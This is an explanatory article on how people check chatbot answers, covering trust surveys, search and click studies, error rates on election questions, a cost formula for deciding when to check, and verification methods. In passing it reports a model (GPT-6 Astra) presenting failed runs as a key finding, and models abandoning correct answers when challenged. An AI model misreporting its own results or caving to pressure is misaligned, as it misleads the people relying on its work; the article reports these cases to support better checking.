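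But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the quiz. People who looked things up and found that the chatbot was often wrong may have reported less trust as a result, which could explain some of the link between checking and distrust.

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students who used chatbots every day, and found no link between how much they trusted a chatbot and how much they said they check its answers. 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. The correlation between the two was 0.01. Pyae suggests that checking is a routine, like proofreading, that people can follow whether or not they distrust the text.

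The survey makes a moderate or strong link unlikely among people like its respondents, but it can't rule out a weak one. It also measured each attitude with a single question. People may overstate how much they check, so the browsing records are better evidence of what they do. Still, both studies suggest that checking is largely a habit that only some people have.

Pyae also asked people what they always check. Facts came first (68%), followed by numbers (52%), work-related material (48%) and creative ideas (37%). Many had learned to doubt particular things, such as maths and references, after seeing chatbots get them wrong. One recalled a chatbot confidently giving the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. An advantage of choosing what to check by type is that the choice doesn't depend on how right an answer feels. But a habit formed around an old model's mistakes may miss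 the mistakes a new model makes.

In the quiz, people's attitudes mostly affected how readily they accepted the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more, or felt familiar with the topic, did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones, and were slightly less accurate overall. They rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question too hard because they had already found a source that disagreed with the chatbot.

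Knowledge of chatbots was more useful. People who said they understood more AI terms did better when the chatbot was wrong and not detectably worse when it was right. They didn't check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found.

### Why searching the web did not help

People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, which is surprising for questions with factual answers. The likely reason is that, for each question, Yazan and colleagues had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in search results.

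The right answer to the mirror question is bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study. A 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several sources call elephants the first. On another question, a Wikipedia list puts Venezuela ahead of Colombia for plant diversity, although the most recent figures put Colombia ahead. Someone who got "elephants" or "Venezuela" from the chatbot and then searched could easily find a page that agreed. Participants said they chose answers mainly because sources agreed. But the chatbot had searched the web too, so the page that seemed to confirm its answer could have been the source of the error.

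The extension recorded which pages people opened, but not what they read there. Someone who opened three pages about elephants would count as having checked more than someone who found the date of the dolphin study on one page, so the result doesn't mean that searching is useless. A university catalogue, for example, would show whether a dissertation title is correct. But a page that agrees with the chatbot is weak evidence when both may have the same source.

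People could have caught one of the errors without searching, by comparing the answer with the question, much as they can test the answer of 10 cents by putting it back into the bat-and-ball problem. When asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths, the chatbot sometimes named the *Anopheles* mosquito. *Anopheles* is a group of insects, not a single animal, and mosquitoes kill people by spreading disease, not by eating them. The right answer was a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century.

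People who used other AI sources more got more answers right overall. But they were no more accurate on the questions where they used those sources more than they usually did. The people who used them more may have differed from the others in some other way, so this is only weak evidence that a second model makes a good check.

### Warm answers

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a friendly tone affects what people accept. They randomly assigned each person a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which rewrote the same answers with emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The odds of people agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot.

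The researchers conclude that warmth makes people more likely to accept the chatbot's answer when they are uncertain. However, the odds of agreeing with a right answer rose almost as much (about 1.9 times), though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to accept answers in general, not just wrong ones.

Warmth had no detectable effect on how often people checked or how many questions they got right. Agreeing with more of the chatbot's wrong answers does not necessarily lower a person's score, because each question had four options and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining their decisions, and four of them disliked it.

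### Checking in real conversations

People in a quiz know that they will have to choose an answer, and this quiz had a search button on every page. Biswas and Lin (2026) looked at ordinary use instead in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. They analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two public collections covering 2023 to 2025. Users had shared their conversations publicly in one collection and had agreed to let researchers use them in the other.

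In 368,644 of these pairs, the user responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those cases. Questioning meant asking for a source, an explanation or confirmation, and disputing meant calling the answer wrong or offering a different one. The share of all checkable answers that users questioned or disputed must be lower, because Biswas and Lin left out answers that got no reply.

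Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned or disputed at least about 71% of the answers. This resembles the split in the quiz between people who always checked and people who never did. But a user may also dispute answer after answer because the chatbot keeps making mistakes, and Biswas and Lin didn't measure which answers were wrong.

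#### Authority without a link

A search for set phrases flagged about 31.9% of the answers as appealing to research, reports, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. When someone reviewed a small sample of the matches, about two thirds were genuine, which would lower the first figure to about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address. A phrase like "according to the official notice" can make an answer sound already checked, even if the answer has no link to the notice.

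Users probably saw many more links than these figures suggest, because the released data don't preserve all of them. Perplexity is a search tool that shows its sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the data contain a web address. Of the Perplexity answers that sounded as if they cited something, 40% have no source in the data. The collection of shared conversations has no comparable source field for ChatGPT or Gemini.

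In a smaller study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded what users see on the screen. They asked each of nine chatbots 30 questions in July 2025. All nine showed references within their text, and the 270 answers contained 1,517 references.

#### Responses to doubtful wording

Hedging is one of the few features of an answer's wording that give readers some reason to check it, but users hardly responded to it. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of questioning to accepting was 10% higher than when it didn't, and the ratio of disputing to accepting was 4% higher. If users questioned 12 unhedged answers for every 100 they accepted, they would question about 13 hedged answers for every 100 they accepted.

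Users reacted more strongly when the chatbot partly refused a request, and they questioned answers with links more often than answers without them. These are correlations, so they don't show that links make people question answers. The subject and type of the request and how far the conversation had gone predicted users' reactions slightly better (discrimination of 0.59) than the features of the answer did (0.55), but neither predicted them well, since 0.5 is chance.

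The conversations also have no record of clicks or outside searches, so a user who checked an answer in a library before asking the next question counts as accepting it. Typing "are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the user consulted only the chatbot that wrote the answer. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about 90% of the questions and disputes it identified, but nobody measured how many it missed.

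### How often people open the sources

Browsing data can show some of what the conversations leave out. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues tracked 900 American adults during March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a model-written summary that Google places near the top of the results, with links to sources.

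| | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Overviews appear more often for some kinds of search, such as questions, which could explain part of the difference. But the difference remained when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording and length of the search. A later experiment, which its researchers describe in ProMarket, gives stronger evidence that the overviews themselves reduce clicking. In early 2026, they recruited more than 1,000 people and removed the overviews for some of them, chosen at random. Where overviews appeared, they cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches with no clicks by 34.5%.

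By early December 2026, Google was giving website owners click figures for its AI search features. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) checked ten sites and found that people clicked through from these features less than half as often as from ordinary search. But *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that some owners saw higher rates than for ordinary search, and that the rate depends heavily on what people were searching for.

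A low click rate doesn't prove that people check too little. Someone who wants to know how to spell "necessary" has no reason to open a source, and people who do open one may just want to read more. None of these studies recorded whether the summaries were wrong, so they can't show whether the few clicks were on the summaries with errors.

Even people whose task is to judge accuracy may open few sources. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to assess answers from the nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. Students used ChatGPT's references the most, but the rates were only about 22% for hovering over them and 12% for clicking. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from chatbots with poor references. The sample is too small to give precise rates.

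### Where checking breaks down

Someone who accepts a wrong answer may never have doubted it, may have doubted it without checking, or may have checked and missed the error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that most experiments can't distinguish these cases. All 18 studies they compare examined whether people relied on the answer, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt.

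Users may see little reason to doubt a chatbot that speaks for an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital, because the organisation seems to stand behind the answer. In a 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. There is little direct evidence about how people check such chatbots. None of the studies tested whether people check more on subjects where errors are common or serious, such as medical advice or a refund policy.

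Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in people's mouse and keyboard activity. They planted errors in GPT-4's answers, instructed the model to defend them, and had 77 people use it to rank items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They compared the activity of people whose finished work contained many of the errors with that of people whose work contained few.

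In the trip-planning task, people who kept many errors often pasted whole paragraphs five or six times a minute and left them unedited. Those who kept few errors pasted less and sometimes edited what they pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully before using the model. In the ranking task, they typically read the model's answer once and then ranked the items themselves, while people who relied heavily on the answer went back to it for each item.

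Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time, as if something seemed wrong, and then typed a question to the model that had made the error. Its replies persuaded them, a pattern that a simple count of checks would miss. One person asked, "But there is no air on the moon?", which was a good objection to the model's recommendation of matches. One participant said that they had discussed their disagreement with the model and that "it convinced me".

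These patterns are only suggestive. Anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors, so the link between pasting and errors is partly automatic. People also had only 15 minutes for each task, and the researchers had warned them that they might earn less if they didn't use the model or take the work seriously. Some probably accepted answers to save time. The model also had instructions to defend its errors, which may have made asking it again less useful than usual.

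### Signs of badly aimed checking

Some signs of poorly chosen checks are visible in a person's browser history and conversations. Someone who looks up everything, even a synonym for "happy", or nothing, even the dose of a medicine, isn't choosing what to check. Someone who often asks a chatbot "are you sure?" but never opens another source is relying on the chatbot to settle their doubts.

Another bad sign is always stopping a search at the first page that supports the chatbot's answer, especially if the chatbot cited that page. So is a document with long passages copied from the chatbot and no sign that anyone opened a source for the names, dates and figures. Opening many pages can hide the problem, since a person taking the quiz could have opened a dozen about elephants and still got the answer wrong.

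## Deciding how much to check

A feeling that an answer is right counts as evidence only so far as it comes with right answers more often than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how far it should move a reader. The sum is easiest with odds, meaning the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

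odds after the feeling = odds before × (how often right answers feel certain ÷ how often wrong answers feel certain)

Suppose someone gets 60% of a set of puzzles right, and has a flash of insight with 70% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones. The odds that any given answer is right are 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. If the answer came with a flash of insight, those odds are multiplied by 70 ÷ 20, or 3.5, which gives 5.25. The chance that the answer is right therefore rises from 60% to 84%.

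Now suppose the same person reads an answer from a chatbot that gets 90% of such questions right. Its right answers feel certain 85% of the time, but its wrong ones read nearly as well and feel certain 75% of the time. If the answer feels certain, the odds that it is right rise from 9:1 to 10.2:1, which raises the chance from 90% to 91%. The person should rely on this answer more than on their own insight, but almost entirely because of the chatbot's record.

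Doubt would be more useful to this reader than certainty. It comes with 15% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, so it raises the chance of an error from 10% to about 16%, while certainty lowers it only to 9%.

Those rates are invented. The first experiment by Shaw and Nave provides real ones, if we treat accepting an answer as a sign that it felt right. The chatbot was wrong on half of the puzzles, and people who consulted it accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The ratio of those rates is 1.16, so acceptance raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only about 54%. Rejection was much more informative. People rejected 7.3% of the right answers and 20.2% of the wrong ones, so a rejected answer had only about a 27% chance of being right. Acceptance is a rough measure of whether an answer felt right, since some people may have worked through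 the puzzle and others may not have cared.

### When a check is worth its cost

A 5% chance of error is fine for a synonym and alarming for a dose of medicine. Ibrahim and colleagues cite models in which people's reliance depends on how likely they think the system is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. Whether a check is worth making also depends on how good the check is. The calculation needs six quantities:

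- *q*, the chance that the answer is wrong
- *L*, the loss from an error that nobody catches
- *c*, the cost of the check
- *d*, the chance that the check catches and repairs an error if there is one
- *f*, the chance that the check wrongly overturns a right answer
- *G*, the loss when that happens

Accepting the answer without a check costs qL on average. Checking costs c, plus q(1 − d)L for the errors that the check misses, plus (1 − q)fG for the right answers that it spoils. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when

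qL > c + q(1 − d)L + (1 − q)fG

which rearranges to

q > (c + fG) ÷ (dL + fG).

Checks and mistakes are easier to compare when both are measured in minutes. A one-minute check might repair 80% of errors and wrongly overturn 2% of right answers. If either kind of mistake wastes ten minutes, the threshold for checking is 1.2 ÷ 8.2, or about 15%. If either wastes 500 minutes, roughly a working day, the threshold is 11 ÷ 410, or about 2.7%. The table also includes a worse check and one that never overturns a right answer.

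| One-minute check | Threshold if a mistake costs 10 minutes | Threshold if a mistake costs 500 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs 80% of errors, overturns 2% of right answers | 15% | 2.7% |
| Repairs 20% of errors, overturns 2% of right answers | 55% | 10% |
| Repairs 80% of errors, overturns no right answers | 12.5% | 0.25% |

The row for the worse check may better match the quiz where people searched the web and found pages that repeated the chatbot's mistake. At low stakes, such a search is worth a minute only if the answer is more likely to be wrong than right. If a check takes at least as much effort as it could save (c is at least dL), it isn't worth making even when the answer is certainly wrong, and ignoring the answer would be better.

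When the stakes are high, the 2% of right answers that the check overturns matters more than the minute it takes. If one answer in 100 is wrong, checking all 100 corrects 0.8 errors on average and overturns about two right answers. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the check does more harm than good whenever fewer than about 2.4% of answers are wrong, however high the stakes.

The two losses often differ, though. Someone who wrongly doubts the dose of a medicine and phones a pharmacist may lose 20 minutes, while someone who takes a wrong dose could lose far more than a day. With L at 500 and G at 20, the threshold falls to about 0.35%. L should also include harm to other people. If a lawyer saves a few minutes by not checking and cites an invented case in a filing, the client bears much of the loss.

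### Finding the error rate

The best starting point for q is a recent test of the same model on the same kind of question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) compared models with reasoning (working through a problem before answering) switched off and at its maximum. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists scores for newer models.

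The American midterm elections have drawn unusually close attention to voting rules. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports a test of seven AI services, conducted for her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

| Kind of question | Source | Model | Not answered correctly |
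|---|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzles, maximum reasoning | *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| | | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2% |
| The same puzzles, reasoning off | *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% |
| | | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% |
| Simple tasks, many with pictures | Kelly and colleagues | The best five of 18 | 2–4% |
| Voting logistics, October 2026 | Gardner | Seven AI services | 14% |
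| Hard factual recall | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate | 33% |

Some of these figures can't be used directly in the formula. The 33% for factual recall includes any questions that the model declined to answer, so the share it got wrong may be lower. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of their screening models had failed, so a current model should do better on ordinary simple questions. Changing a single setting took GPT-5.6 Luna from failing three quarters of the puzzles to failing almost none, so a user who doesn't know which setting produced an answer can't tell which rate applies.

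The voting figure is also an average. Gardner reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four, and ChatGPT to one in ten.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes a June test of six chatbots on 15 voter questions for each of ten states. The researchers reached five of the chatbots through developer interfaces, which other companies' software uses to call a model, and warn that these may lack the safeguards of the consumer products. They also asked each question only once and chose states where the rules had often changed or were in dispute, so the error rates they found are probably higher than those a typical voter would encounter.

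### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Ibrahim and colleagues ask what a score of 85% on a standard test would mean to an everyday user. Even an accurate score would mean very little. For example, the average error rate for voting logistics is 14%. If users should check answers only when the error rate is above 15%, the average suggests that nobody should check. But the rate is about 33% for Claude and about 10% for ChatGPT, so Claude users should check and ChatGPT users needn't.

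The error rate also depends on what the researchers count as an error. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, 29% of the English answers fell short, but more than half of those were correct but incomplete, leaving out something a voter might need. About 12% of the English answers were outdated or wrong. One chatbot, Meta's Muse Spark, twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Taken alone, the 90% figure would greatly overstate how often chatbots get the facts wrong.

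The checking rule should count only errors that would cause the loss L. For a voter who could lose their vote, the 13.9% of answers with an outdated or inaccurate fact matter less than the 5.9% that, by Gardner's count, could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. This 5.9% rate is still well above the 2.7% threshold for high stakes, and the state's election website is quick to consult.

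A harder task on the same subject can have a very different error rate, so a chatbot that reliably gives the date of an election may still be a poor source for the names on the ballot. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test in which six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 guides for US addresses. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri.

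Even within one test, errors tend to cluster on certain tasks. Kelly and colleagues grouped their tasks into sets of four close variants and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant four times. The best five models were right about 97% of the time on a single try. If their errors had been random, they would have got all 16 right only about 61% of the time, but the actual average was 85.8%. So the models almost never failed on most sets and failed fairly often on a few, and the 3% average error rate describes neither group well. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the average overstates the error rate for someone who only asks about text.

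Some of the bunching is predictable. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes missed that a policy or figure had changed, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In the American test by de la Fuente and colleagues, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. A reader has reason to raise their estimate of q for a rule that changed recently or varies by place, and for a question in a language the model handles less well.

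Readers can then adjust the estimate using signs in the answer itself, with the same odds calculation as for a feeling. Suppose the chance of error starts at 14%, and asking again changes 30% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones. A changed answer then raises the chance that the original was wrong to about 33%, while an unchanged one lowers it only to 11%. These rates are invented too, but they show why a changed answer is a good reason to check and a repeated one is weak reassurance.

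### When to accept an answer without checking

If q is below the threshold, accepting the answer unchecked is the right decision, even though some of those answers will be wrong. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, each mistake loses the reader ten minutes, and the reader has the better one-minute check from the table. Accepting 100 answers unchecked leads to two errors and loses 20 minutes. Checking all 100 takes about 124 minutes, including the time lost to missed errors and spoiled answers. An observer would still count the two accepted errors as overreliance, so the best policy for this reader isn't the one with the least overreliance.

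L is also small when you will soon notice a mistake and it will do no harm. If a chatbot suggests a keyboard shortcut, trying it is quicker than looking it up. This doesn't apply to a command that deletes files, because the files will be gone by the time you notice the mistake.

Accepting an answer can make sense at quite high error rates if the alternative is worse. Someone who would be wrong 30% of the time on their own can cut their errors by two thirds if they accept answers that are wrong 10% of the time. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. One interviewee, Caulfield, said a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine would be "ecstatic". Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, said AI tools should be compared with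 existing search tools, which were never neutral either. These comparisons are a good reason to use a chatbot instead of a search engine, but they don't justify skipping a check that takes seconds.

Rejecting answers because they feel wrong can do more harm than accepting all of them. Half of the answers from Shaw and Nave's chatbot were wrong, and so were most of the answers people rejected. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time and people had reacted the same way, about 87% of the answers they rejected would have been right. When a model is accurate, doubt is a good reason to check an answer but seldom enough reason to reject it.

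People won't estimate six quantities before accepting a recipe, and they don't need to. Most decisions aren't close, so it's enough to know which side of the threshold an answer falls on. The calculation is more useful for setting a rule for a whole class of answers, such as "always look up doses" or "never look up synonyms", than for deciding case by case.

### When the error rate is unknown

Often nobody has tested the current version of a model on the kind of question at hand. The threshold is then a better starting point than the error rate, because readers usually have some idea of how much harm a mistake would do. If the threshold is 2.7%, accepting the answer means assuming that fewer than about one in 37 such answers is wrong, and few readers have grounds to assume that on an unfamiliar subject. If the threshold is 55%, they can usually accept the answer without knowing much about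 the model.

A reader who can only guess at a range of error rates should use the average of the possibilities, not the worst one. Suppose the error rate seems equally likely to be 1% or 21%, which averages to 11%. That is below the 15% threshold for a mistake that wastes ten minutes, so the reader should accept the answer in that case, but it is above the 2.7% threshold for a mistake that wastes a day, so the reader should check it then. The average is enough because the expected time lost under each choice is linear in q.

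Someone who expects to ask many similar questions has another reason to check the early answers, because the results help narrow the range of plausible error rates. A short run of correct answers narrows it less than people might think, since a model with a 15% error rate will still get ten in a row right about 20% of the time. A log of checked answers gives a better estimate of the error rate as it grows.

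A reader who can't check an answer can also do without it. If acting on a right answer gains B and acting on a wrong one loses L, acting beats doing nothing only when q, the chance that the answer is wrong, is below B ÷ (B + L). In the paid versions of the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues, where the gain and the loss were equal, that limit was 50%. If a right answer would save ten minutes and a wrong one would lose 500, the limit is about 2%. When the loss is large and no good check is available, it is often better to wait, ask someone who knows, or choose a step that can be undone.

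## Carrying out a check that can expose an error

A check is useful only if a wrong answer would probably fail it. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If 80% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones fail a check, an answer that passes has only about a 2% chance of being wrong. Rereading is usually about as weak as a check that only 10% of wrong answers fail. An answer that passes such a check still has about a 9% chance of being wrong, barely less than before.

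### Asking the model whether it is sure

Typing "Are you sure?" takes a second or two and feels like a check. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tried it on four models after each had answered 200 maths and reasoning questions. Separately, they replied "You are wrong!" to the same answers, whether or not the answers were wrong.

| | Right at first, of 200 | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
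|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers when asked if it was sure, and corrected only 6 of its 67 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro kept nearly all of its right answers, but 24 of its 31 wrong answers were still wrong afterwards. Newer models have replaced all four models tested and may react differently. The reactions varied so much between models, and between two ways of expressing doubt, that a user can learn little from a reply to "Are you sure?" unless somebody has measured how that model responds.

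The length of the reply matters too. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small open models on multiple-choice questions and limited how much they could write before answering again. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and dropped 8% of its right ones, so its accuracy hardly changed. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and dropped 14% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose from 66% to about 72%.

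Lee gives a rule for when a challenge helps. If *a* is the model's accuracy at first, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it drops, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive only when a < c ÷ (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with the longer replies, that limit is 76%. The same sum puts the limit at about 95% for Gemini 3 Pro and 14% for GPT-5.2 in the "Are you sure?" test. An accurate model has more right answers to lose. If it is right 95% of the time, a challenge helps only when the model corrects wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it drops right ones.

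Even when a challenge raises accuracy, the user can't tell from the challenge alone which changes are corrections and which are new errors. Over 100 questions, Qwen3-4B's longer replies produced about 15 corrections and 9 new errors.

Users can also spoil the test by saying what they suspect. In *Not One Belief* (2026), small open models mostly kept their errors when the researchers simply asked again. Telling the models "I think that's wrong" made their answers unstable but didn't steer them toward the right one. Naming an answer pulled the models toward it, whether it was right or wrong. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that when a user insisted on a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points for Nemotron and 13 for gpt-oss, even though the researchers had given the models all the evidence they needed.

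Asking again with a changed prompt can be more informative. *Second Guess* (2026) tested small models on the same questions with an original and an altered prompt. On one set of hard exam questions, the model Granite changed 32 of its 53 wrong answers but only 10 of its 47 right ones, so a changed answer was a good reason to look further. The other 21 wrong answers stayed the same, and a check that relied on changes would have missed them.

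### Five steps

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to dispute a deduction from a deposit. The chatbot replies with a page of advice, including that they have 30 days to file.

1. Write down your own answer or expectation, if possible before reading the model's. The tenant vaguely remembers "a couple of weeks" from the lease. A rough guess is enough to make a mismatch noticeable.
2. Pick out the claim on which the decision depends. Most of the page is about photographs and the tone of the letter, where a mistake would do little harm. A wrong deadline could lose the dispute.
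3. Choose a check that suits that claim. The deadline is a legal rule for one place, so the tenant opens the housing authority's own page.
4. Decide beforehand what would count as failure. Here it is any deadline shorter than 30 days. A longer one would also show that the chatbot was wrong, but the tenant would lose nothing by it.
5. Act on the result. If the page gives 14 days, the tenant files within 14 days and looks up the other legal claims in the reply, since one error makes others more likely. If the page doesn't mention a deadline, the answer has neither passed nor failed, and the tenant phones the authority or files at once.

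The first step is meant to keep a model's answer from replacing the one the reader would have given, as happened to some people in the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues. Some interfaces now require users to enter their own answer before seeing the model's.

The fourth step guards against explaining a failure away. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a model making this mistake. The research group Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A rule written before the experiment, that a run cut off by the token limit doesn't count, would have exposed the flaw in the setup.

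### Calculations, code and arguments

In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Polya divided problem-solving into four stages and called the last one "looking back". He advised people who have an answer to test the result and the argument, and to see whether they can reach the result another way. Putting the answer of 10 cents back into the bat-and-ball problem is one way to test the result.

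A formula can be checked against simple cases where the answer is already known. One of Polya's examples is the formula for the diagonal of a box with sides a, b and c, which is √(a² + b² + c²). If c shrinks to zero, the box becomes a flat rectangle, so the formula should give the rectangle's diagonal, √(a² + b²), and it does. Swapping two sides shouldn't change the result, and doubling all three should double it.

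Suppose a chatbot had given a + b + c instead. That formula passes the swapping and doubling tests but fails when c is zero, because it gives a + b, and a rectangle's diagonal is shorter than the sum of two adjacent sides. The formula √(a² + b² + 2c²) passes the doubling and zero tests but fails the swapping test, because swapping a and c changes the result. Different mistakes fail different tests, so it helps to try more than one.

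The same check works for household sums. A £12,000 loan over 24 months costs £500 a month without interest, so a borrower can tell that a chatbot's figure of £480 a month with interest is wrong without knowing the loan formula.

The best check for code is usually to run it on tests whose expected results come from a source other than the chatbot that wrote it. Suppose a chatbot writes a function that counts the days between two dates and treats every fourth year as a leap year. If the chatbot also writes the tests, they may contain the same mistake, and the function will pass. It will also pass any test that uses only dates from 1901 to 2099, because the rule is correct for those years. But 1900 wasn't a leap year, so a programmer who checks a calendar will count one day from 28 February to 1 March 1900, while the function will return two.

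An argument is invalid if its premises could be true while its conclusion is false. You can look for a counterexample by keeping the argument's form and changing its terms. For example, "All our suppliers are insured, and some insured firms have gone bankrupt, so some of our suppliers have gone bankrupt" has the same form as "All dogs are animals, and some animals are cats, so some dogs are cats." The second argument has true premises and a false conclusion, so the first is invalid too.

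Failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence than finding one, especially if the search was casual. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. Someone who tried the first thirty values might accept a chatbot's claim that it always gives a prime. It's quicker to try the value most likely to break the claim. With n = 41, every term is a multiple of 41, so the total can't be prime.

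### Facts and citations

A reader can check a factual claim by opening the source and finding the passage that supports it. A citation needs two checks, since a real source may not contain the claim. The reader can use a court database or library catalogue to confirm that the case or paper exists, and then has to find the relevant passage. A title search alone would miss the error if a chatbot cited a real trial as evidence that a drug prevents migraines when the trial only tested whether it relieved them once they had started.

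People who judge sources for a living can still skip these steps. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. One task compared articles about bullying from two groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has a few hundred.

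All the fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often thought both were reliable, and 60% of the students preferred the College. Seven historians took the reference list under the College's article as a sign of quality. Most of the ten references were to journals, but the others included an online dictionary and two news blogs.

The fact checkers did better largely because they left the College's page to look elsewhere. They did so after about half a minute on average, and one left after eight seconds to search for the organisation's name. Nine of the students never left the page. Wineburg and McGrew call the fact checkers' approach *lateral reading*, which means opening new browser tabs to see what others say about a site before reading it closely.

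In another task, the website minimumwage.com described its parent organisation as a nonprofit research group. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the website and the organisation. Every fact checker found the firm, taking about three and a half minutes on average. Six historians and 40% of the students also found it, but took roughly twice as long.

The groups were small and differed in more than their reading habits, so we can't tell from the comparison how much lateral reading would help other people. But a later paper on teaching the method, *Lateral reading* (2021), cites earlier courses in which school and college students improved after learning fact checkers' strategies in person. With a chatbot, the method applies to the pages it cites. The reply itself has no "About" page, and studying it more closely repeats the historians' approach.

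### Searches that bring back the same mistake

A web search can make a false claim more believable. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, some of them false or misleading. In the first, people encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false article true.

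In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched the other way. Waiting for fact-checks to appear didn't solve the problem, since the effect was about as large when other people judged the same articles three to six months later.

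Searching also increased belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 points in the fifth. Belief in false articles rose by 10.7 points in the fifth experiment. So searching made people more likely to believe articles in general, and only a little better at telling true ones from false ones.

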